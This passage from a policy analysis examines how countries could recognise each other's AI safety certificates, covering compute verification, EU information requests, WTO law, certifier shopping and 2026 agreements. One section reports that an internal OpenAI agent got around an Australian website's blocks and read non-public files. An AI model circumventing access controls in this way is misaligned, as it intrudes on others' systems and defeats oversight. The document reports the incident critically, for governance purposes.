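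| How much compute trained it | B does not know how many tokens the developer used | B knows neither the parameters nor the tokens |
| What happened inside the company | Nothing | Nothing |

B can use the weights to find the number of parameters, P, in the formula 6 × P × D, but not the number of training tokens, D. Training the same model on twice as many tokens would produce a file of the same size.

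The last row contains most of what a certificate of safety practices is meant to cover, such as security, internal use of unreleased models and any test results the developer discarded. Even at the lowest AI Assurance Level, the auditor gets a few internal documents, which a government that has only downloaded the model does not have.

The results may not apply to the product that people in B use. CAISI did not test the service that Z.ai runs, and warns that tests of it might give different results, especially on safeguards. Somebody else could also download the weights, train the refusals out of the model and offer it under a new name. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce a safeguard after the weights are public. B could reasonably recognise a test of what GLM-5.2 can do, but a certificate of its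 safeguards would be of little use.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI had an AI agent research public spending on medicine, using an internal model that lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public models. An Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked the agent's requests. The agent got around the blocks and read files that were not public. It apparently reached no patient records, and Australian ministers described the effect as minor. Because the model was internal, testing OpenAI's public products could not have warned Australia about it.

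Australia found out 84 days after the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on government emails released in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It then wrote to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day.

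The Australian government was slow too. The agency that runs the website took five days to confirm the flaw and nine to tell the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Meanwhile, OpenAI published reports on six other incidents but not this one, possibly because it puts incidents that affect outsiders on what it calls a "Slow Track" for publication, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains.

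OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

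An American certificate would probably not have helped Australia. The Illinois law, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. A developer could comply fully, or correctly decide that a minor breach abroad did not count, without telling Australia. A recognition agreement would therefore need its own rule requiring developers to tell the affected country directly, by a deadline and at a monitored address. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

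Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This commitment is useful, but without a law or an agreement, Australia depends on OpenAI to keep it.

### The Commission sends questions it can enforce

The European Commission can formally request information from developers of general-purpose models instead of waiting for them to volunteer it. It sent its first requests in August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

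Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters that the Commission had sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about twenty (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation, which might in time make evaluations from different countries easier to compare.

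Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead a company, because under another part of the AI Act nobody has to answer a simple request. For general-purpose models, however, a company that ignores a request or gives a false answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's safety rules. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission may run its own evaluation of the model.

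According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These powers solve part of country B's problem, because a developer that wants European customers now has a strong reason to answer, whatever the law at home requires. But the answers are still the developer's own account. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

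The Commission has begun to look for other sources of information by opening channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on someone else's model. Such a company could tell the Commission if the model behaves differently from how its documents describe it, but would know little about how the model was trained.

The threat of a fine also works best against companies with money to lose in Europe. If a developer sells nothing there and posts its weights online, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine or to stop people from sharing copies.

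### Five remedies and what they cost

The EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union, who keeps the technical documents available for the authorities. If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the Commission why. This costs a large developer little, and it gives B someone it can send an order to. But the representative may be a small firm that has many clients and knows only what they have told it. Even a real local office does not guarantee that a company will answer questions. In December 2025, the Commission carried out a surprise inspection of the Chinese online marketplace Temu in Ireland, in a case about foreign subsidies. It has since taken the preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

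**Inspectors from a third country.** If A will not admit B's inspectors, it might admit inspectors from country C, which both trust. Britain has come closest to this role. Britain's AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, and it published its findings within a week. CEPA argues that AISI is respected in both Washington and Brussels. But Britain shares intelligence with the United States, so China would hardly regard Britain as neutral. A Chinese developer would need inspectors from another country. B would also have to accept C's judgement about records that B never sees.

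B's inspectors could read the developer's records in a **secure reading room** and leave without copies, much as Illinois will let developers insist that auditors work on their premises. This works well for trade secrets but doesn't help with records that A has classified or that the developer never made. The inspectors should be able to choose documents from a complete index, because otherwise the developer could prepare a favourable selection, as PIP did for its auditors. B also needs inspectors who can understand the records and remember them accurately. They might not be able to explain their conclusion in public, which would make a refusal hard to defend.

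Under partial recognition, B accepts only the claims that somebody has tested. For GLM-5.2, it might recognise CAISI's finding on the cyber ability of the exact version CAISI ran, but nothing about how Z.ai trained the model. The FDA similarly accepts Slovak inspections of only certain kinds of medicine factory. The main drawback is that customers may mistake a narrow finding for general approval, and a developer may encourage them to.

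B would still need a rule for claims that nobody has tested. For compute, it could presume that a highly capable model was trained with more than the threshold amount until the developer shows otherwise. A developer that kept its total secret would then face the same duties as one that disclosed a large training run.

B could refuse all recognition by default until the developer discloses enough. In the mild form, A's certificate has no effect in B, and the developer must satisfy B's regulator directly. In the strict form, B keeps the model off its market, which would deprive people in B of a useful and often cheap product. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven tests. Keeping a model off the market would also do little to prevent misuse if its weights are public, because people who want to misuse it are unlikely to be deterred by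 its lack of a certificate.

These remedies work best together. A representative could receive the questions, B's inspectors could read the answers in a reading room, and B could recognise whatever they confirmed. I expect B would need strict refusal only for models that could do serious harm and whose developers had rejected every confidential way of showing their records.

### Does refusal by default protect local companies?

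Critics can object that a government could use disclosure rules to keep out foreign competitors. It could demand records that it knows a foreign developer cannot hand over, perhaps because the developer's home government has classified them, and then blame the developer for refusing. Local companies would find these demands easier to meet, since they already know the regulator and work in its language.

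The suspicion is reasonable, because the governments that ask for disclosure also want their own AI industries to succeed. In the interview where she described the EU's requests, Virkkunen also called for faster development of European models so that Europe would not depend on Chinese and American ones. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, reports on both the safety of Chinese models and how far they trail American ones.

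Defenders of the rule can reply that B has no other way to protect itself from a claim it cannot check. If B accepted certificates without evidence, developers that disclosed their records would bear a burden that secretive ones avoided, and more of them might stop disclosing. The WTO agreement also lets the importing country insist on being satisfied before it accepts a certificate, and it can hardly be satisfied without seeing the records.

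This reply justifies asking for evidence, but B could still abuse the request. B could make abuse harder by publishing the list of required records in advance and applying it to its own developers. It could also offer a reading room or a third country's inspectors to any developer with a genuine secret, and give written reasons when it refuses. The WTO agreement requires members to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones when they assess products, though it may not cover AI models that customers use online.

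An even-handed disclosure rule would be uncomfortable for many governments. If B had required a score of at least 33 on the 2025 transparency index, it would have turned away Meta, Mistral and xAI as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index is too broad to serve as a legal test, but the example suggests judging a disclosure rule by whether it treats equally secretive local and foreign developers alike. If it excludes only the foreign ones, other countries have good reason to call it protectionism.

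## Why would states accept or refuse each other's certificates?

Even if country B's regulator can check what country A certifies, B's government may refuse the certificate. It may also accept a certificate it can barely check, because it would otherwise know nothing. Recognition affects a country's trade and its control over its own market, so governments will weigh those along with the evidence.

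### Who gains from a single audit?

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says certification helps companies enter foreign markets, spares them some repeated checks and lowers their risk of liability. If ten countries each required a $1 million audit at AAL-2, the moderate level of assurance, one shared audit would save a frontier developer $9 million, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The developer would care more about time, since each audit takes months, and about secrecy, since nine fewer teams would read its records.

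A state gains easier exports when other states accept its certificates. A small country with no evaluators of its own gains information it could not have produced when it accepts another state's certificates, but it is also badly placed to notice when that information is wrong. The EU gains less from accepting them, because its market is large enough for it to demand answers from developers directly.

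All states benefit from pooling expertise, since few people can do this work. If one state's evaluators do not have to repeat another's tests, they can examine something nobody has tested yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that AI safety institutes could specialise, with one studying the inner workings of models and another studying how models might help someone make a biological weapon.

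B's audit firms and developers are likely to lobby against recognition, because the audit firms would lose work and the developers would lose a barrier that keeps competitors out.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A recognition agreement normally covers two partners. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a single arrangement for many countries, based on jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries' regulatory systems, not firms or models. The scheme would work as follows:

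1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence work.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The IAIO checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the state can reliably enforce it.
4. Certified states bar imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

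The standards could require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres would not be allowed to rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The model in the example used twenty times the suggested compute threshold, so A's developer would need a licence for it.

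In a stronger version, a state has to write the trade restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Here the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one large market left the agreement, others might follow.

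The ban on imports would cover much more than A's model. If a car maker used the model to design its brakes, B would have to bar the car, although customs officers could not tell from inspecting the brakes which model had been used. Trager and colleagues point to certified timber, which auditors trace from the forest to the shop. But the use of a model is harder to trace than timber, because an engineer can consult several models in an afternoon and record none of it, whereas a sawmill can keep certified logs apart from the rest. A narrower ban, on the models themselves and on products that contain them, would be easier to enforce.

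The scheme protects trade secrets fairly well, because each country's own regulator supervises its developers and foreign inspectors stay out. But this also means that a country accepting another's certificates would learn only that the other country's regulator is competent. A competent regulator can still miss a danger, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

Trager and colleagues leave the IAIO's legal form open. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies. They suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, adds that a few major states could start the organisation and use their trade rules to draw in others.

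### How good are the precedents?

The IAIO borrows from three existing organisations. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that all three monitor whether jurisdictions adopt good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them.

| Organisation | What it examines | What happens to a country that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How each state oversees aviation | Other states can bar its airlines |
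| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | How each state applies shipping rules | Ports can detain its ships or refuse them entry |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Laws against money laundering, and whether they work | It may go on a public list of countries with weak controls |

Aviation is the most encouraging case. Trager and colleagues report that annual civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation must explain much of the improvement. The United States assesses foreign aviation authorities itself instead of relying only on the ICAO's audits, so B might want to keep its own evaluators even if the IAIO had certified A.

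Shipowners can register a ship in a country they have no other connection to, and many choose one with low taxes and light supervision. Ports partly make up for the light supervision by inspecting the ships that arrive. An AI developer could also move to a lenient country, but B would have much less to inspect when the model arrived.

The rules on *money laundering* are closest to what AI would need, because they concern how organisations behave. The FATF also assesses countries against eleven practical outcomes, since a country can pass a good law and ignore it. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent of countries in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody knows how much the rules achieved. The IAIO would have the same difficulty, because it could count AI laws far more easily than the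 accidents they prevented.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh already sort countries into tiers from S to D according to their AI rules, including those on AI agents. Their public sources can show that a country has a law or has published a penalty, but reveal little about how well its inspectors work. The IAIO would have to send people to assess that.

### Access to chips as the incentive

Belfield proposes a different incentive. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states with certified AI regulation. He models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would set the standards and monitor compliance. It would examine companies and data centres, as the IAEA examines nuclear sites, whereas the IAIO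 would mainly examine governments. Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

Like a chip registry, the agreement relies on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. By comparison, the sensitive goods used in nuclear programmes have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield therefore thinks the agreement needs active participation from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The restriction would affect few buyers, since by his estimate only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to be covered.

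Belfield would have governments first register advanced chips, then audit who holds them, then require security features in the chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only after taking these steps.

The threat would give country B leverage only if A had to import its chips and did not belong to the group that controls supply. Withholding new chips would also do nothing about a model that A's developer had already trained. The proposal is therefore better suited to making countries adopt rules than to settling a dispute over one certificate.

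Belfield recognises that countries might smuggle chips, find ways to use fewer, or build their own industries. He also expects some to resent a division between states that are allowed the technology and states that are not, as they do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips, could object, and China might see the scheme as hostile. He replies that American export controls already create these problems, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in.

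That reply assumes that the United States would let a certificate replace its political judgement. It has shown little sign of this so far. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 grouped countries mainly by how close their relations with the United States were, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule.

### Is a model a good or a service?

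If B refuses A's certificate, A may complain that B has broken trade law. The rules that apply depend on how the model reaches customers. A household robot with the model inside is a product, so the WTO agreement on technical barriers applies, and B must accept A's results where possible if it is satisfied with them. If customers in B send questions to servers in A, the developer is supplying a service across a border, which falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). METI, Japan's trade ministry, explains that GATS covers measures affecting all services except those supplied in the exercise of government authority.

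Downloaded weights are harder to classify. They resemble a good because a customer can keep and copy them, but they have no physical form. WTO members have disagreed about how to classify digital products since the 1990s.

Both agreements predate modern AI but could still apply to it. In a 2009 ruling against China, the WTO's Appellate Body found that an older commitment on distributing sound recordings also covered distribution over the internet. Trager and colleagues rely on this case in assuming that trade law applies to AI, though they accept that this is debatable.

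B has more freedom if the model is a service. UNCTAD notes that the GATS has few duties that apply to every service, one of which is to treat all WTO members alike. A country has to open a market, or treat foreign suppliers no worse than local ones, only where it has specifically promised to.

Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, allows a member to recognise licences or certificates that a supplier obtained abroad, either on its own initiative or by agreement, but does not require it to. According to a commentary reproduced by Law Insider, a site that collects legal documents, recognition must not be exclusive. A member that has a recognition agreement must give other members an adequate opportunity to join it or negotiate a similar one. If it recognises certificates without an agreement, it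 must let other members show that theirs should be recognised too. Members also may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade.

So a group of allies could recognise each other's AI certificates, but if China asked to join, they would have to consider the request. They could still refuse, and the refusal would be much easier to defend if they had already published their criteria.

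Article VII concerns the licensing and certification of *suppliers*. A certificate that a developer followed its safety practices fits this description well. A certificate of training compute describes a model, so the article covers it less clearly.

### Can a state refuse a model because of how its developer made it?

Trade agreements deal most easily with the properties of a product, such as the strength of a helmet. They also cover production methods that affect the product, and B could argue that a developer's safety work affects how its model behaves. The argument is weaker for a chair that a carpenter designed with an uncertified model, since the chair is the same either way. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions in trade law can "arguably" extend to production methods, citing the legal scholars Ziegler and Sifonios.

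The closest precedent is a dispute over shrimp, which the United States barred from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify such a ban but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. It had also kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught with turtle-safe nets.

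The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that were comparably effective. When Malaysia challenged the ban again, the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

The IAIO proposal does well on one of these points because it lets each country choose how to meet the standards. But it would shut out a careful developer whose government had not obtained certification, which counts against it on another. The founders could reduce the legal risk by letting such a developer qualify individually, perhaps after an IAIO audit. This would weaken the pressure on the developer's government to obtain certification, but people in B would not lose a safe product because of that government's failure.

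### When do the exceptions apply?

If a refusal breaks a trade rule, B can still defend it under a general exception. Both the GATS and the GATT, the corresponding agreement on goods, allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided that B does not discriminate unjustifiably or use them as disguised trade barriers.

According to Trager and colleagues, WTO panels consider four things when they decide whether a measure is necessary: the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Suppose B bans A's model because it distrusts A's auditors. Preventing serious harm is clearly important, but A could argue that B had less restrictive options, such as testing the model itself or sending inspectors to read the developer's records in confidence. If people can already download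 the weights, A could also argue that the ban achieves little.

Trager and colleagues, who proposed trade controls based on agreed international standards, think these controls would probably pass this test if they were effective. States have not yet agreed on such standards. A country that imposed controls alone would find them harder to justify.

A state does not have to negotiate before it refuses another state's certificate. When the United States banned online betting from Antigua, a WTO panel held that it should have consulted Antigua first. The Appellate Body reversed this in 2005 because the outcome of talks was uncertain. The United States still lost in part because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. A ban on a foreign AI model could fail for the same reason if the state exempted its own developers.

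Governments might prefer the *security exception*, which lets them take action they consider necessary for their "essential security interests". It covers only a short list of situations, including military supplies and a "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could review whether such an emergency existed. Controls on chips that an army might use could qualify, but refusing a certificate because of ordinary doubts about an audit would not.

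Even a clear violation of WTO rules might have few consequences. Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case undecided. The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead. Among other members, trade law mostly affects how a government explains its refusal to accept another state's certificates.

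### Would developers look for the laxest certifier?

If states recognise each other's certificates, a developer that fails one country's audit can try another's, and a single pass gives it access to every market in the scheme. Suppose a scheme has ten certifiers, each wrongly passes an unsafe developer 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. An unsafe developer that applies to all ten then has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.95^10).

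Certifiers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because auditors read the same research and use similar tests. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of unsafe developers have a fault that every certifier would miss. Each certifier errs independently on about 3.1 per cent of the rest, so its overall error rate is still 5 per cent.

| Certifiers' errors | Passes on the first try | Passes at least once in ten tries | Passes if two certifiers must agree |
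|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 40% | 0.25% |
| Partly shared | 5% | 28% | 2.1% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If certifiers tend to make the same errors, a developer gains less by trying another certifier, but B also learns less from a second opinion. If B required two certificates, it would want them from teams that worked in different ways.

*Shared records of refusals* are a more direct remedy. Later certifiers would know where to look if they could read why the first had refused. If this cut their error rate to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one pass in ten tries would fall from 40 to about 13 per cent. A scheme could also forbid anyone else to certify the developer until it had corrected the fault. The records would have to include applications as well as refusals, because a developer could otherwise avoid a recorded refusal by withdrawing when an audit began to go badly.

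The leading ship classification societies, which inspect ships for their owners, have a similar rule. When an owner moves a ship to another society, the old society passes the ship's record to the new one, so the owner cannot easily escape an order for repairs. Sharing records can also spread mistakes. If one certifier wrongly refused a careful developer, that developer would have trouble everywhere, so it would need a quick way to appeal.

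*Peer review* matters because a developer that knows the certifiers can choose the laxest. Suppose that nine of the ten wrongly approve an unsafe developer 2 per cent of the time and the other does so 32 per cent of the time. The average is still 5 per cent, but an unsafe developer that applies to the laxest first has nearly a one in three chance of approval on that attempt. If other certifiers reviewed that certifier's work and got its error rate down to 5 per cent, even a developer that tried all ten would succeed only about 21 per cent of the time. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their effort on the weakest members.

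Few organisations can currently audit a frontier developer, which limits the chance that an unsafe developer will find one that passes it. If each certifier independently had a 5 per cent chance of passing an unsafe developer, the chance of at least one pass would be 14 per cent with three certifiers and 40 per cent with ten. The 5 per cent rate is invented, since nobody has measured how often AI auditors pass an unsafe developer.

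Peer reviewers would also have to look beyond paperwork, because a register of refusals would not reveal two common failures of certification described in *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021). A company can display the certificate without really changing what it does, or it can meet every requirement without achieving the certificate's purpose.

### National champions, sovereignty and poorer countries

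State A's regulator might be lenient because the developer's exports benefit A's economy, while people in state B bear some of the risk. Trager and colleagues fear that governments could compete through lenient regulation until standards fell everywhere.

The incentive is limited because people in A use the model too, which gives A's government its own reasons to want it safe. These reasons are weaker where the harm would fall mainly abroad, for example if safeguards worked well in A's language but badly in B's. B could ask for its own specialists to join A's audit team on such questions. It could also insist on repeating a few randomly chosen tests of A's each year. If A refused both, B would have good reason to doubt A's certificates.

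Some governments would object that recognition reduces their sovereignty, because foreign officials would in effect decide what their citizens may use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for an international AI organisation, concluded that a body with binding powers would regulate AI best, but that countries would not agree to one until they had settled its purpose and membership. It therefore suggested starting with a forum for debate. Trager and colleagues answer the objection by giving their IAIO no power to command states and leaving each government to write and enforce its own laws.

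A country that exports software is formally free to stay outside, but it could hardly do so if its main customers barred uncertified AI. An importing country such as B gives up much less sovereignty under ordinary recognition, because it can keep its own rules and the right to withdraw.

*Poorer countries* might have to pay for a regulator they do not otherwise need, or lose export markets because their firms use a cheap model from an uncertified country. Under the IAIO proposal, a state could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies but keep the power to punish them. ICAO offers similar help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

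Help with monitoring does not give these countries a say in the standards, so if the founders reserve board seats for states with advanced AI, they would also need to guarantee seats for the others. Most countries have no frontier developer to supervise, so founders could charge them little and ask only that they control domestic sales of models. Requiring a full licensing system from every member would exclude many countries for no clear gain in safety.

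### Four designs compared

B could recognise A's certificates in four main ways. It could accept them without asking for anything in return, find A's rules equivalent to its own, negotiate mutual recognition, or share a certifier with A.

| Design | Cost | Trust needed | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral acceptance | Low: B studies A's certificates and changes its own rules | High, because A owes B no information or access | Easy: B changes its rules back |
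| Equivalence | High: B studies A's rules and how A enforces them | Highest, because A's rules replace B's | Moderate: B must explain what has changed |
| Mutual recognition | High at first: each side examines the other's auditors | Moderate, because B's rules still apply and B can inspect | Moderate: the agreement sets terms for suspension |
| Joint certifier | Highest to set up, but low for each audit if many countries share it | Less in A, more in the shared body | Hard: B would have to rebuild its own capacity |

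Unilateral acceptance suits claims that B can partly check or that would do little harm if false. For example, B might accept A's itemised figures for training compute and apply its own threshold to them. Unilateral acceptance works poorly for safety practices because A would have no duty to tell B that an auditor had withdrawn a finding. B could reduce that risk by accepting only certificates that expire quickly.

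Equivalence would save developers the most work, because they would follow one set of rules, but at present it would be hard to justify. Evaluators disagree about how to measure the danger, so state B cannot easily judge whether state A's different rules give the same protection.

Mutual recognition suits safety practices better than training compute, at least between countries that are willing to open their auditors' work to each other. The initial cost is high because it covers the inspections that give each country reason to trust the other's certificates. Two countries with only one frontier developer between them might find it too expensive.

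A joint certifier could spread that cost and give small countries access to expertise they lack. It could certify countries, like the IAIO, or audit developers directly. Scholefield and colleagues propose a version of direct auditing, in which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. With only one certifier, developers could not shop around. But if that certifier made a mistake, every member would accept it, and no other certifier would be there to catch it.

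Under any of the four designs, B should keep the power to act alone in an emergency. When a Russian airliner crashed in Egypt in 2015 after taking off from Sharm el-Sheikh, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport without waiting for ICAO. B might need to suspend a model just as quickly, before anyone has established whether A's certificate was wrong.

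## How close do existing international arrangements come to mutual recognition?

In the second half of 2026, governments and AI safety institutes signed a series of agreements on AI. Several borrow words from trade law, such as "recognition", "verification" and "standards", which can commit a government to a great deal or to almost nothing. A scale of five steps, applied to countries A and B, makes the agreements easier to compare:

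1. *Exchanging information*: A tells B about risks, incidents or test results, and B decides what to do about them.
2. *Agreeing test methods*: A and B settle what to measure and how, so that they can compare their scores.
3. *Testing jointly*: A and B test the same model and discuss what they find.
4. *Accepting results*: B's regulator applies B's rules to A's test report instead of repeating the test.
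5. *Accepting certificates*: B's regulator also relies on the conclusion of A's auditors that the developer meets a requirement.

The last two steps correspond to the two phases of the American router agreements, in which a country first accepts foreign test data and then foreign approvals. The hardest move is from step three to step four. Before that, B can take part fully and still test every model itself, so it loses little if A's work is poor.

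The table places each arrangement at the highest step its parties have taken or promised to take. The last column lists steps they only hope for or plan to "explore".

| Arrangement | Parties | Highest step taken or promised | Further steps mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes in several countries, including the United States, Britain and Singapore | 3 | None |
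| Canada–South Korea memorandum (July 2026) | The two countries' AI safety institutes | 2 | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 founding countries | 1 at most | None reported |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 20 countries and the EU | None, since it mostly asks others to act | 2, and an institution to enable verification |
| US–China dialogue (September to November 2026) | The two governments | 1 | None agreed |
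| UK–Canada partnership (October 2026) | The two governments | 2 | 3, and "recognition" of security practices |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | 2 | None |

None of the seven arrangements reaches step four. Two older mechanisms come closer, though neither gives a government's approval to a frontier developer's practices. The accreditation network does not bind governments, and Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows agreements at step five only for high-risk systems.

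### Institutes that test but do not regulate

The network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is highest on the scale because its members have tested models together and published shared practices for automated evaluations. But the joint tests did not require any country to use another's scores in place of its own.

Some members could not make that promise, because they test models without regulating developers. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who heads South Korea's institute, says it sees itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa". South Korea's science ministry supervises developers, so it would have to decide whether a foreign test result satisfied Korean law.

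Kim was speaking about the memorandum that his institute signed with its Canadian counterpart in July. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) announced that the two institutes would exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations, consult each other regularly, and support "internationally recognized and interoperable" standards for evaluating frontier AI. "Recognized" describes the standards, not the test results, so two institutes could follow the same standard and each still insist on running its own tests.

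The memorandum is therefore only just at step two. The institutes have promised to work on common methods but have not yet announced any.

### What Britain and Canada mean by "recognition"

Britain and Canada have come closest to the language of mutual recognition. In October 2026 they renewed a 2024 partnership on AI security, under which they will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices" (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026).

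This could mean that each government would recognise the other's finding that a developer follows good practices, which would be a real move towards steps four and five. It could also mean that shared standards would help companies recognise and adopt good practices. The mention of "broad uptake" favours the second reading. The sentence does not specify who would do the recognising or what evidence they would need. On either reading, the standards are supposed to make recognition possible later, and the two governments still have to write them.

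Other parts of the partnership may do more to build the trust that recognition needs. Britain and Canada plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence group with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. An institute might use this channel to send an ally findings on weapons that it would never publish. They will also hold regular exchanges on how they evaluate models.

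They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, though both would be particularly useful. A Canadian official who spent six months at the British institute could judge how hard its testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, which is difficult to tell from a test score.

### Who signed the Paris call, and to what?

Governments and developers signed the same agreement, the Paris call, on 9 November 2026. Lists of its signatories differ because the call remained open after the ceremony. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

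The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has an earlier list of signatories, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and a note that the statement "is being updated". The list includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society signatories. Early press reports also differ on which governments signed. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, counted six governments, while the broadcaster Global News included Japan.

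The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results. The Canadian version leaves it out, so verification may have been added late.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards and methods. This puts the call at step two. They also promise to ensure compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent third-party evaluation. A national authority could use this clause to recognise a standard written abroad, but it would not have to accept anyone's finding that a developer had met that standard.

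This resembles a certification scheme, but the call doesn't specify what makes an evaluator competent or who would accredit one, and it includes no request for countries to accept evaluators approved by another country. The developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements.

The promise to publish results could be more useful to countries without their own evaluators. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test protocols and results. Sierra Leone, for example, could then rely on British or Japanese findings without negotiating a treaty. This would be unilateral acceptance, so nobody would be obliged to warn Sierra Leone if a finding turned out to be wrong. The findings most relevant to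 weapons would probably be too sensitive to publish.

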